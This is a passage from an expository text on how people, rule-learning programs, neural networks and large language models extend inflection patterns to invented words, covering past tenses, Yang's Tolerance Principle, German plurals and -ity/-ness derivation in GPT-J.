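Albright and Hayes tested whether the sound of a verb affects how good its regular past tense sounds. They had their program score a large set of ordinary-sounding invented monosyllables and picked 41 on which its predictions differed widely. "Blafe" ends in a voiceless fricative, and since every English verb with such an ending is regular, "blafed" should sound especially good. "Spling" should sound better as "splung" than as "splinged", which should be mediocre. "Bize" should sound good as both "bized" and "boze", and "gude" should not sound good with either a regular or an irregular past tense.

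In one experiment, participants read each made-up verb in a short text and filled in its past tense. For example, they read that the chance to "rife" would be exciting, then completed a sentence about a friend who once did so. Most wrote "rifed", and a few wrote "rofe" or another irregular form. In a second experiment, participants rated several possible past tenses of each verb from 1 to 7.

The participants strongly preferred regular forms overall, and they liked irregular forms only where existing irregular verbs supported them. All three accounts are consistent with this. Surprisingly, the ratings of regular forms also varied with the sound of the verb, in the way the program predicted. Across the 41 verbs, the program's scores correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.745 for regular forms and 0.570 for irregular ones. The correlations with the share of participants who volunteered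 each form were 0.695 and 0.333, respectively.

Albright and Hayes tested whether "splinged" sounds bad only because "splung" sounds good, an explanation that a defender of the single rule could offer. They found that competition could not explain the whole effect. Competition was also equally strong in the other direction, as some irregular forms sounded worse because the verb also fitted a strong regular pattern. These results count against a rule that ignores sound, but they leave room for a weaker version of the theory in which speakers also store some regular forms and compare new verbs with them.

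The analogical model, which Albright and Hayes built for comparison in their 2003 paper, also did worse than the rule learner. It favoured implausible answers based on one very similar verb, which is a natural risk when s is as small as 0.4. It also missed patterns that depend on one abstract property of a word. For example, verbs ending in voiceless fricatives are regular whatever the rest of the word sounds like, but the model compares whole words, so irrelevant sounds affect its answers. Albright and Hayes conclude that speakers extend patterns using many rules, each with a score.

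The comparison was not neutral, because the researchers chose the verbs with the help of their own program, though this did make for a sensitive test of its predictions. They also adjusted the program after seeing the results. Merging can go wrong when an exception resembles a regular form, as "burnt" does. Suppose the program has learned 600 verbs and has a rule that adds "t" after obstruents (consonants such as "p", "s" and "g" that obstruct the airflow), which is right for 300 of the 360 verbs it applies to. If "burn, burnt" is added, the program merges it with the other verbs and gets a rule that adds "t" after any consonant. The new rule is right for 301 of 511 verbs, a ratio of 0.59, so the program predicts that "prant" is a tolerable past tense for an invented verb "pran".

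Albright and Hayes thought "prant" was absurd, so they added a penalty for rules that get nearly all their correct results from a narrower rule inside them. The rule that produces "prant" is one of these, since it applies to 151 more verbs than the narrower rule but gets only one more right. But participants rated forms like "prant" surprisingly highly, and the program matched their ratings best with the penalty switched off. Albright and Hayes suspect the ratings were high because Americans find "burnt" literary and therefore prestigious. That may be right, but part of the program's close fit still came from choosing the penalty setting to suit the data.

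Rácz and colleagues repeated the comparison between rules and analogy with 156 invented verbs, all modelled on irregular families, and found that the two models fit people's choices almost equally well. They measured how often each model gave a higher regularity score to a verb that someone had made regular than to one that someone had made irregular. Guessing would score 0.5, the rule learner scored 0.586, and the analogical model scored 0.581. Both models' scores are low, partly because speakers differ so much in their taste for irregular forms. Each model also explained some choices that the other did not, so the researchers conclude that both rules and analogy shape people's choices.

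The rule learner had no irregular rule for 28 of the verbs, such as "cheen" and "kleem", because too few known verbs supported one. Participants still sometimes gave these verbs a past tense on the pattern of "keep, kept". The analogical model can produce such forms because the known verbs it draws on may each resemble the new verb in a different way, with no property common to them all. Comparing whole words therefore helped here, although it hid the pattern for "blafe". Researchers have since used both models to diagnose how language models inflect invented words.

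### How new words change old preferences

Rácz and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the case of "sprive". Participants chose between regular and irregular past tenses for invented verbs, first alone, then in a matching game with an automated partner who also chose past tenses, and then alone again. Some partners used regular forms more often than the participant had, and others less often. The researchers separately varied which verbs the partner made regular. Some partners followed the usual tendencies of English speakers, some reversed them, and some chose at random.

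Participants moved towards their partner's overall rate of regular forms, but which verbs the partner had made regular also mattered. After playing with a partner who chose at random or in reverse, participants' own choices followed the usual tendencies less closely. A stronger or weaker default rule could explain the change in overall rate but not this second effect, because it would shift all verbs alike.

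The researchers then gave each model the partner's forms as additional known words. The analogical model's fit to the later choices rose from 0.602 to 0.681, while the rule learner's rose only from 0.610 to 0.625. The rule learner appears to have gained less because a new word changes a rule for every word it covers, whereas people's preferences shifted verb by verb. The best prediction of the later choices combined the rule learner trained on ordinary English with the analogical model trained on English and the partner's forms. That would make sense if people form something like rules from long experience and treat recent words as individual examples, but a short game with verbs chosen because they look irregular is limited evidence for such a general account.

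### How many exceptions a rule can have

None of these three models settles when a pattern becomes a rule in the first place. The linguist Charles Yang, in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, proposes an exact threshold. A rule that could apply to N different words is productive if the number of exceptions, e, satisfies

e ≤ N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 verbs the limit is 21 exceptions. If e is larger, the learner memorizes the words that follow the pattern and does not extend it.

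Yang derives the threshold from the time it takes to find a form. Suppose a speaker checks a list of exceptions one by one, the most common first, and applies the rule only after reaching the end. A regular verb then has to wait for all e exceptions. Without a rule, every word is on the list and the speaker searches until the right one turns up. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The average number of steps without a rule is then N / H(N), where H(N) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. With a rule and e exceptions it is

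(e/N) × e/H(e) + (1 − e/N) × e

For 100 words, the full list takes 19.3 steps on average. A rule with 10 exceptions is worth having because it takes only 9.3 steps, but one with 30 exceptions takes 23.3, which is slower than the list. A rule stops being worth having at just over twenty exceptions. Replacing H(N) with ln N gives the simple formula.

The limit grows more slowly than the vocabulary. A rule covering ten words can tolerate four exceptions, or 40%, but a rule covering 1,000 words can tolerate only 144, or 14%. A learner who knows 150 irregular verbs must also know 893 regular ones, for a total of 1,043, before -ed becomes productive. In five million words of English speech to children, Yang counts 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 are irregular, below the limit of 147. A child whose first verbs are mostly irregular would start over the limit, and might later fall below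 it and begin to say "goed". To check this for a particular child, researchers would need to know how many verbs the child knew on the day of the first error, which they cannot learn from ordinary recordings.

A growing vocabulary can also push the number of exceptions to a rule back over the limit. Children sometimes say "I said them no", on the pattern of "I gave them a book". Of the 40 most common English verbs of this type, 10 do not allow the pattern, which is just within the limit. Of the 50 most common, 16 do not allow it and the limit is below 13, so a child who learns more verbs should stop extending the pattern without correction from adults.

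Unlike the Minimal Generalization Learner's scores, the threshold is all or nothing, and experiments with artificial languages support that. Schuler, Yang and Newport taught young children nine invented nouns. In one group, five nouns shared a plural ending and the other four each had their own, while in another group three shared an ending and six did not. The threshold for nine nouns is 4.1 exceptions. Nearly all the children in the first group used the shared ending for new nouns, but none in the second group did, although it was the most common ending they had heard. A learner that took the best-supported pattern would have used it in both groups. Emond and Shi found a similar contrast in 14-month-olds, who extended a word-order pattern that held for 11 of 16 items but not one that held for 10.

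The main criticism of the derivation, made by Wittenberg and Jackendoff and separately by Kapatsinski, is that the brain works in parallel, so it is odd to base a theory of language on a one-by-one search. Yang replies that parallel brains do many things in sequence, such as reciting the digits of π. He adds that, across almost 40,000 words, a word's frequency rank predicts reaction times better than its frequency does, as one would expect if people search down a ranked list.

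But a more awkward problem, which Yang himself reports, is that the nine-noun experiment doesn't meet the derivation's assumptions. With so few words, ln N is a poor approximation of H(N), and the exact calculation allows only three exceptions, while the children tolerated four. In one version the five regular nouns were also the most frequent, so listing all nine would have been faster than using a rule, but the children used the rule anyway. The infants' items were all equally frequent, contrary to Zipf's law. Yang calls the principle's success puzzling. The formula may still describe what children do, but these results count against the explanation that they do it to save search time.

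The count also depends on which words the rule is supposed to cover. When no pattern meets the threshold for a whole vocabulary, Yang lets the learner divide the words into classes and look for a pattern within each. He does this for the German plural, where no ending comes close to the threshold. With enough freedom in choosing the classes, someone could find a productive rule almost anywhere, so Yang requires independent evidence that children already know the distinctions that define them. For German, he cites studies in which children master the gender of nouns before their plurals.

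### When a rule is one item on a list

The Minimal Generalization Learner makes the distinction between a rule and a list of heuristics less clear, because it ends training with both. It has one rule that adds "d" to any verb and many narrow rules that amount to heuristics, such as adding "t" after voiceless fricatives. The same merging process produces the broad rule and the narrow ones, and the same formula scores them. For the four irregular families in Rácz and colleagues' study, the program used 32 irregular and 12 regular rules, many of them overlapping. It also keeps many rules that never determine an answer, because a more reliable rule always takes precedence.

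Deleting the program's broadest rule would change few answers, because narrower rules already produce the right form for most regular verbs. The program also gives the correct past tense for "out-Bach", an invented verb meaning to outdo Bach, because its rules refer to features of sounds, and the foreign sound at the end of "Bach" shares features with "f" and "k". A foreign sound is therefore a less decisive test than it appears, since a list with abstract enough cues can handle cases that none of its examples contained.

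Analogy can also behave like a rule. The psychologist Emmanuel Pothos argues that applying a rule means judging similarity by only one or a few of an object's properties, and that judging by overall similarity is the other end of the same scale. For example, if the Generalized Context Model ignored everything about a word except that it is a verb, all stored verbs would be equally close to a new one, and the model would favour -ed for every new verb with the same confidence, whatever it sounded like.

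How a learner settles conflicts between its rules can matter as much as which rules it has. Some rule systems apply the most specific rule that fits, whereas Albright and Hayes's program gives priority to the most reliable one. For "splive", the most specific rule works for three of the eight verbs it fits, and the most reliable works for 698 of 712. Two learners with the same rules would therefore form different past tenses, "splove" from the most specific rule and "splived" from the most reliable.

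## Neural networks trained to inflect words

Researchers can't choose which verbs a child hears, but they can choose which verbs a network is trained on, in what order and how often. They can also retrain the same network from a different starting point and compare the results. If a network makes the same errors as children, then its way of learning can produce those errors, but children may still learn differently. The result may also depend on training data unlike anything a child hears.

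### The 1986 network

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland proposed that people can speak in accordance with a rule without storing the rule in their minds. They compared this to a honeycomb, which has a regular shape that a rule can describe. The shape comes from the forces that balls of wax exert on one another, and the rule is not stated anywhere in that process. They built a network to show that the past tense could work the same way.

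The network has a fixed number of units, each either on or off, so words of different lengths had to be represented as patterns over the same units. Rumelhart and McClelland split each word into overlapping groups of three sounds, counting the edge of a word as a sound. The middle group in "came", for example, is the vowel with "k" before it and "m" after it. With 35 distinct sounds there are 42,875 possible groups, and a separate unit for each would have required about two billion connections. The researchers instead used triples of sound features. One unit comes on for any word in which a vowel stands between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, as "k" and "m" do. This coding needed only 460 units for the stem and 460 for the past tense. They also switched on most of the units for similar triples, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over to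 verbs that sound like it.

A connection runs from every input unit to every output unit, which makes 211,600 in all, and each connection has a weight that starts at zero. To form a past tense, each output unit adds up the weights of its connections from the input units that are on. It then comes on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ) / T))

where net is that sum, θ is the unit's threshold and T controls how random the response is. If the sum exceeds the threshold by three times T, the unit comes on about 95% of the time. During training, the program compares each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is off but should be on, the weights from all active input units go up by 1 and the threshold goes down by 1. If a unit is on but should be off, the changes go the other way. The procedure is the same for regular and irregular verbs.

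A miniature version with eight input and eight output units shows how this can lead to overregularization. Each input turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular pattern keeps the first two and swaps 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. One of the 18 possible inputs, 1-4-7, is an exception and stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained this network on the exception and one regular example, 20 times each, after which each output unit was right almost 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all 18. After ten rounds the network applied the swap to the exception, and after 40 it still got the exception wrong more than half the time. After 500 rounds it was nearly always right. By then, units 1 and 4 had strong connections that together overrode the swap, and other weights had shifted so that similar inputs such as 1-5-7 stayed regular. The network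 therefore stores the exception and the regular pattern in the same set of weights.

The main simulation used 506 verbs, 420 for training and 86 for testing. The network went through the ten most common verbs ten times, then through the full training set 190 times. When training expanded to include the 410 new verbs, the share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80%. For about the next 20 rounds, regularized forms of the common irregular verbs had a greater combined strength than the correct forms. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. The temporary drop in performance on the common irregular verbs is much deeper than in most children's records.

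The network also matched some finer details of children's speech. Preschool children often leave a verb that ends in "t" or "d" unchanged in the past tense, and the network did the same. As children get older, forms like "wented", which add the ending to the past tense instead of the stem, make up a larger share of their errors. The network's errors shifted in the same direction.

For most of these results, the researchers gave the network a few candidate past tenses and measured how well each one matched its output. Allowing any string of sounds as an answer throughout training would have taken over three years of computer time, so they did this only for the 86 test verbs. The network produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", each alongside a regular form. For 60 of the 72 regular test verbs, the correct past tense was among its answers, and it never produced the wrong version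 of the regular ending.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, went through the same answers and reached a different verdict, judging 20 of the 72 results for regular verbs (28%) to be seriously wrong. For six of the verbs, including "jump" and "soak", no past tense was strong enough to count as an answer. For another 18, at least one wrong form was strong enough to count. The network's answers included "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour", and for seven verbs it doubled the ending, as in "typted" for "type".

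Rumelhart and McClelland had defended such errors by noting that children don't apply rules perfectly either. The children in Berko's experiment gave regular past tenses for only 51% of the invented verbs. But adults have no trouble forming the past tense of "soak", and Pinker and Prince argue that a theory of how children learn must also explain what they can do as adults.

They trace the failures to the lack of a variable, a slot that any stem can fill. The network has only connections between particular sound features. If a new verb has features that were rare in training, or features that favour different endings, the output may be weak or garbled. The network is thus closer to a list of heuristics than to a single rule, although its cues are weighted and all act at once. Because it represents stems only by their sound, it also can't give the identical-sounding "ring" and "wring" their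 different past tenses, "rang" and "wrung". It could learn patterns found in no human language, such as adding "t" to words that begin with "b", as easily as it learned the regular past tense. This makes it hard to use the network to explain why so many languages have a simple default.

Pinker and Prince also object that the network's performance on irregular verbs dropped exactly when the 410 new verbs were added, and argue that a different training schedule could have produced almost any curve. They looked for a similar change in the psychologist Roger Brown's records of three children. The share of regular verbs in the children's vocabularies stayed close to 50% throughout, with no consistent rise before the errors began. Most common nouns have regular plurals, so there is no early period in which irregular plurals dominate. Yet Adam, one of the three children, said "feet" nine times in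 the records before he first said "foots".

This objection is strong against the sudden jump from 20% to 80%, and the later counts by Marcus and colleagues support it. But the timing of Brian's errors in Maslen and colleagues' recordings suggests that vocabulary may still play some part.

Pinker and Prince also point out that a set of rules could produce the same U-shaped curve. They sketch a program that stores candidate rules, strengthens each one whenever a known verb fits it, and lets the candidates compete over a verb. A candidate's score is its strength multiplied by the share of the verb's features it matches. Suppose an irregular candidate has a strength of 1 and matches 75% of the features, while the regular candidate has a strength of 2 and matches 20%. The irregular form wins by 0.75 to 0.4. Once the regular candidate reaches a strength of 4, it scores 0.8, and the program begins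 to overregularize a verb it used to get right. The curve is poor evidence for either networks or rule learners, because both can count examples and let patterns compete, and that is enough to produce it.

Perfect answers would not show whether a network had learned a rule. The network might carry out a rule as a computer's circuits carry out a program, and the rule would then describe exactly what the network does. Or none of the network's parts or states might correspond to the rule, which would then be only a rough summary. Rumelhart and McClelland held the second view of the past tense. Pinker and Prince called this view eliminative connectionism (connectionism is the study of the mind through such networks).

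### A later network on the same task

Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut found it unclear who had won the debate. By then, several researchers had built improved networks, but many of these solved an easier problem. Some handled only invented three-syllable words, and others chose a type of ending without producing the word.

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, returned to the full task with an encoder-decoder network, a design that engineers had developed for machine translation. The encoder reads the stem one sound at a time and represents each sound in the context of the others. The decoder then uses these representations to produce the past tense one sound at a time, stopping when it produces an end marker. The network can therefore preserve the order of sounds in words of any length, which the 1986 coding could not do. In that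 coding, "slit" and "silt" had no triple in common despite containing the same sounds, while "algal" and "algalgal", two different words in the Australian language Oykangand, had the same triples.

The dataset contained 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular. The network trained on a random 80% of the verbs for 100 passes, and 10% each were held out for validation and testing. It learned 99.9% of the regular training verbs and 97.6% of the irregular ones. On the test verbs, which it had never seen, it was right for 98.9% of the regular verbs and 28.6% of the irregular ones. Most of the new irregular verbs it got right were prefixed versions of verbs it knew, such as "retell" and "withdraw". When it got an irregular verb wrong, it always overregularized it, as in "throwed", and never produced blends like "ated". It made a few strange errors on regular verbs, such as giving "thun" as the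 past tense of "thin".

Kirov and Cotterell compare these results with an accuracy of about 67% for the 1986 network. That figure matches Pinker and Prince's count for the 72 new regular verbs, so the closest comparison is with the later network's 98.9%. The improvement is still large, though the later network also learned from nearly eight times as many verbs.

The comparison with explicit rules is much closer. Albright and Hayes's rule learner got all the new regular verbs right and all the new irregular ones wrong, scoring 94.5% to the network's 95.1%. The two differ more clearly on irregular verbs from the training set, for which the rule learner never ranked the irregular form first. This is consistent with the words-and-rules theory, in which irregular forms are stored in memory.

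Kirov and Cotterell also used their network to answer an objection about sound patterns that several endings share. The "s" in "walks" and the "t" sound in "walked" are both voiceless to match the "k" before them, but a network that learns only the past tense can't make use of this shared pattern. When they trained one network on four verb forms at once, marking each input with the form they wanted, it learned the past tense in fewer passes through the training data than a network trained on the past tense alone, and reached about the same final accuracy.

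Unlike Rumelhart and McClelland, they kept the training data the same throughout. There was no general period of decline, but some irregular verbs switched back and forth between correct and incorrect forms. The network's past tense of "cling" was "clinged" after five passes, "clung" after 11, "clinged" again after 14 and "clung" after 18, and kept changing before settling on "clung". For these verbs, the pattern resembles the long mixed period in some children's records more than a single U-shaped curve.

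Homophones remained a problem because the network still received only sounds. Kirov and Cotterell also concede that it could probably learn patterns unknown in human language, such as reversing every word, so that "brag" becomes "garb". They ask whether the network generalizes correctly and whether its errors look human. They deliberately avoid the question of whether it uses rules, because they would call any system that picks up predictable patterns rule-governed.

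To answer the second question, they tested the network on the nonce verbs from Albright and Hayes's experiment. For each verb, they compared the probability the network gave to a past tense with the share of participants who had produced it. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which equals 1 if both measures put the forms in the same order. The network scored 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, ahead of the rule learner's 0.35 and 0.36. However, these results came from a single trained network.

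### The same training with different seeds

Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same kind of network ten times on Kirov and Cotterell's verbs and ten times on the full list of 4,253 verbs that Albright and Hayes had used. Only the random seed differed within each group. All the networks came close to the best possible score on their training verbs, but on the nonce verbs their rank correlations with people's answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's results were near the top of both ranges, so they were probably not typical.

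The instability arises partly because the networks usually put more than 98% of the probability on one past tense. For the invented verb "nold", one network gave "nolded" 98.7%, "nelt" 1.2% and "neelded" 0.04%. When nearly every regular form has a probability close to 1, tiny differences determine the ranking and therefore the correlation.

Corkery and colleagues therefore tried a measure that doesn't compare probabilities across verbs. They counted the verbs for which a network's five most likely answers included every past tense that Albright and Hayes had suggested. The share also varied with the seed, from 39% to 47% in one group of networks and from 29% to 44% in the other. The networks nearly always agreed on the most likely past tense, which was usually regular, but rarely on the second most likely.

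Shah and colleagues name the seed as one source of such differences in learned goals too. Two inflection networks with different seeds would usually have given the same past tense for a new verb, and they differed mainly in which other forms came close to being chosen. A test that records only each network's first answer will miss most of this variation.

People also differ in how readily they use irregular forms, so a network might be a better model of one speaker than of the average speaker. To test this, Corkery and colleagues trained 50 networks and drew 100 answers from each for every verb, treating each network as a participant. The combined answers generally followed the human pattern, with more irregular forms for verbs that resemble many real irregular ones. The match for individual verbs was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for regular forms and only 0.19 for irregular ones.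 The networks also used irregular forms too often. People mostly left "chind" unchanged in the past tense, while the networks most often produced "chound", by analogy with "find, found".

The researchers compared the models on eight measures, covering both the past tenses people produced and the ratings they gave. The rule learner matched people's responses best on six, and the 50 combined networks did on the other two. The rule learner had some advantage because its designers had used it to choose the verbs, but the result still reverses the ranking obtained with a single network.

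Shorter training improved the match. After ten passes instead of 100, the average correlations were 0.47 for regular forms and 0.50 for irregular ones. But the networks then got only 6.5% of the real irregular verbs right. Adults know these verbs and still have mixed intuitions about new ones, and the networks did not combine the two after either ten or 100 passes.

### The German plural and the rare default

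English is a poor test of whether a network has learned a default, because a network that extends the most common ending would also favour -ed. German plurals can separate the two explanations. German nouns can take -(e)n, -e, -er, -s or no ending, sometimes with a vowel change. None of these endings covers a majority of nouns, and only about 4% of nouns take -s.

In 1995, Gary Marcus and other researchers, including Pinker, argued that -s is the default plural ending in German. Their evidence included its use with family names, acronyms, shortened words and recent borrowings. Because -s is rare and these nouns have little in common in sound, a learner could not arrive at this default by copying either the most common pattern or the most similar nouns. The researchers predicted that a network would extend frequent endings instead.

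They tested the claim with 24 invented nouns, 12 that rhymed with real German words and 12 with unusual but permissible sounds. The 48 participants rated different plurals of each noun, and rated -s highest for two of the rhyming nouns and seven of the unusual ones. If -s is the default, it should do better on unusual nouns, as it did here.

Later experiments found less support for -s. McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020), in *Inflecting when there's no majority*, asked 150 German speakers to produce and then rate plurals for the same invented nouns, all presented as neuter. They also trained 25 encoder-decoder networks, each with a different seed, on a collection of 11,243 real nouns, part of which they kept for testing. They then gave the networks the invented nouns. The table shows how often each ending appeared, in percent.

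| Ending | Real nouns in the collection | Speakers, rhyming nouns | Speakers, unusual nouns | Networks, rhyming nouns | Networks, unusual nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -(e)n | 37.3 | 25.0 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| -e | 34.4 | 45.3 | 44.7 | 68.3 | 91.7 |
| none | 19.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| -er | 2.9 | 17.4 | 6.7 | 21.7 | 2.7 |
| -s | 4.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Speakers used -s more often for unusual nouns, but for only 6.4% of them. The increase for -(e)n was larger in percentage points. Speakers also rated -(e)n highest for both kinds of noun, with -s well behind. These results count against the idea that -s is the only default, at least for ordinary neuter nouns, but they don't cover names, acronyms or borrowings, for which the case for -s is strongest.

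The earlier participants may have rated -s highly because of the study's method. They rated plurals in sentences, some of which used the invented word as a family name. German family names always take -s in the plural, and McCurdy and colleagues suggest that seeing them made -s seem more acceptable elsewhere. Results also depend on whether people rate plurals or produce them. In a third of cases, participants in the newer study rated another plural above the one they had produced.

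The networks formed the correct plural for 88.8% of the real nouns they had not seen in training. For the invented nouns, they relied heavily on -e. This was the most common ending for neuter nouns and for nouns of one syllable, though not overall, so the networks had learned which ending suited the context. They differed from people on the unusual nouns. Speakers used -e about as often for these as for the rhyming nouns, but used -er less and -(e)n and -s more. The networks used -(e)n and -s less often for the unusual nouns than for the rhyming ones, and gave more than nine in ten of the unusual nouns -e.

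A list of heuristics that falls back on the locally most common ending would behave in much the same way. A rhyming noun such as "Pind" resembles "Kind, Kinder", which may have pulled some answers towards -er. A noun without such neighbours has less to pull it away from -e. The prediction that networks would extend frequent endings therefore held up better than the claim about -s that had motivated it.

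Results from other models of the German plural are more mixed. McCurdy and colleagues describe an earlier recurrent network that used -s more often for unusual nouns, though it rarely used -s at all. Hahn and Nakisa compared versions of the Generalized Context Model with and without an added rule for -s, and the version without the rule matched speakers better. Neither result shows that a network can reproduce the full range of people's answers, but the failure of one design does not rule out learning the German plural without explicit rules.

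McCurdy and colleagues suggest that networks' answers might match people's more closely if the training data included dialect differences. People in northern Germany, for example, say "Mädels" for "girls", while some southern dialects have "Mädeln". If a network learned from both forms, its answers could vary more. That would help reduce the excess of -e, but it is less clear why it would make the network use -s and -(e)n more often for unusual nouns, as speakers do.

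## Large language models tested on invented words

The networks in the debate over the past tense trained on lists of verbs. Large language models learn to inflect words while learning to predict the next word in vast amounts of ordinary text. That brings them somewhat closer to a child's situation, but it also makes them harder to test. An experimenter has to know that an invented word doesn't occur in the training text. They also have to know which real words do, because the predictions of rules and analogy both depend on the learner's vocabulary. For most commercial models, only the developer can check either point.

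### Models that pass the wug test

In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave a wug test to six language models and 160 people, 40 native speakers each of Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The task was to give the plurals of 30 invented nouns in each language, such as "sottle" in English.

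Five of the models did about as well as people. In Spanish, four of them got every plural right, while people averaged about 96%. In English, people scored 84.8%, partly because they made typing errors and turned words like "fomputer" back into real ones. The sixth model, BERT, an older system that fills in blanks, failed in all four languages, giving answers such as "tree" and "child".

The number of people who speak a language predicted the models' accuracy better than a measure of its grammatical complexity did. The researchers take this as a sign that the amount of training text matters most. But the comparison covers only four languages, and the researchers had no figures for how much text the models had seen in each. Even if they are right, the finding doesn't help show whether the models learned rules or lists of heuristics, since either kind of learner improves with more examples.

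The correct plurals don't show whether a model used a rule or an analogy either. Every expected plural was regular, and the researchers made each noun by changing the first consonant of a real one. A rule turns "rospital" into "rospitals", and so does analogy with "hospital". The two differ for "sungus", where the general rule gives "sunguses" but analogy with "fungus" suggests "sungi". Both people and models sometimes answered "sungi". The researchers scored it as an error, although it was probably the most informative answer in the English test.

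### Sentences on which a heuristic fails

A test can separate two hypotheses only if it includes items for which they predict different answers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced such a test for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right by understanding the sentences, or by using the heuristic of answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. If the first sentence is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the heuristic still gives yes, but the correct answer is no.

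The researchers had reason to suspect that models use this heuristic, because they counted 2,158 examples that supported it and 261 that contradicted it in a standard training set for the task. In 133 of the 261, only the first sentence contained a negation, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A system could therefore keep the heuristic and add a second one for negation, without learning why the first one fails.

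McCoy and colleagues trained four systems on this set, including BERT, which was then among the best. All four scored well on ordinary test sentences. On the new sentences, they were nearly always right when the heuristic gave the correct answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it gave the wrong one. Guessing would have yielded 50%. Systems that were merely confused by the unusual sentences could have scored near that level, so a score near zero means that they gave the answer the heuristic predicts.

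BERT recognized in 39% of cases that "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not imply that the actor saw the doctor, but its accuracy was 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. It recognized 49% of the time that a clause after "if" need not be true, but never that the main clause need not be true either. A broad heuristic with some narrower exceptions would produce such uneven results. Adding such sentences to the training set made the failures less severe, so the systems were at least partly capable of learning the distinction. All four systems tested are obsolete, and their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method can be applied to any system.

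A useful test item is one on which the hypotheses disagree and whose answer a learner could work out. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained small transformers on artificial sentences in which all objects with the same name had the same shape. The models scored at chance when they had to choose the shape of an object whose name was new to them. But both options were shape words, and nothing in the training text linked the new name to either, so even a learner that knew that objects with the same name share a shape would have had to guess.

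Another of Cacioli's tests, which was more informative, included objects whose texture rather than shape stayed constant, and the sentences about them had their own wording. The models chose the right word 98% to 100% of the time when that wording was present, but 14% to 24% of the time when they had only the noun. They had evidently relied on the sentence pattern, although they may also have had a general preference for shape words.

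### Adjectives with -ity and -ness

English has two competing endings for turning adjectives into nouns, -ity and -ness, as in "availability" and "selfishness". *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) uses these endings to test whether a language model forms new words by rules or by analogy. The researchers chose GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters, because its training text is public.

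Adjectives in -able mostly form nouns with -ity, and those in -ish with -ness. Adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either. The researchers generated 50 invented adjectives for each of the four classes, such as "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous", and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns made from them occurred in the training text. They then compared the probabilities that GPT-J assigned to the two possible nouns, using 12 different prompts. Some prompts were direct requests for a noun, and others contained little more than the adjective.

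To find out what rules and analogy would predict, they fitted two models to real adjectives and nouns from the same text. The first, Albright and Hayes's rule learner, follows the most reliable rule that fits a word. The second, the Generalized Context Model, adds up a word's similarities to stored words. One version of each model counted types, and the other counted tokens, which gave common nouns more weight. The table shows how many nouns of each kind the training text contained and how often each version made the same choice as GPT-J.

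| Adjective ending | Nouns in -ity | Nouns in -ness | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 | 1,034 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| -ish | 0 | 1,502 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| -ive | 4,508 | 2,438 | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| -ous | 1,372 | 2,450 | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

For the two regular classes, all four versions always chose -ity after -able and -ness after -ish, so they matched GPT-J equally well. Tests limited to regular patterns, as in most earlier work on grammar in language models, could not have distinguished the four versions.

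For the variable classes, the token-based analogy model matched GPT-J most closely. For example, the most reliable rule for the invented adjective "pepulative" adds -ity after -tive, so both versions of the rule learner predict "pepulativity". The type-based analogy model, which counts each distinct word once, predicts the same, because most known nouns formed from adjectives in -lative end in -ity (88 against 27). But "manipulative" closely resembles "pepulative", and the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The token-based model counts every occurrence, so it predicts "pepulativeness", which GPT-J also preferred.

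The advantage is modest. For -ous, the best version agreed with GPT-J on about two more adjectives in 50 than the next best, and all three other versions did significantly worse. For -ive, its lead over the rule learner based on tokens was about one adjective in 50 and was not statistically significant. The best version also failed to predict about three in ten of GPT-J's choices in these classes.

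When the models counted types (each distinct word once), the rule learner matched GPT-J better than the analogy model did for both -ive and -ous. Counting tokens (every occurrence of a word) greatly improved the analogy model, but hardly helped the rule learner for -ive and made it worse for -ous. The evidence therefore favours analogy weighted by how often each word occurs, and doesn't show that analogy in general describes GPT-J better than rules.

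### Do frequency effects refute rules?

GPT-J might still use analogy for the variable classes and a rule for the regular ones, much as the words-and-rules theory proposes for people. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with real adjectives for which the training text contained only one of the two nouns. They measured how strongly GPT-J preferred the noun it had seen over the one it had not, and compared this preference for rare nouns (up to ten occurrences) and nouns that occurred more than 100 times.

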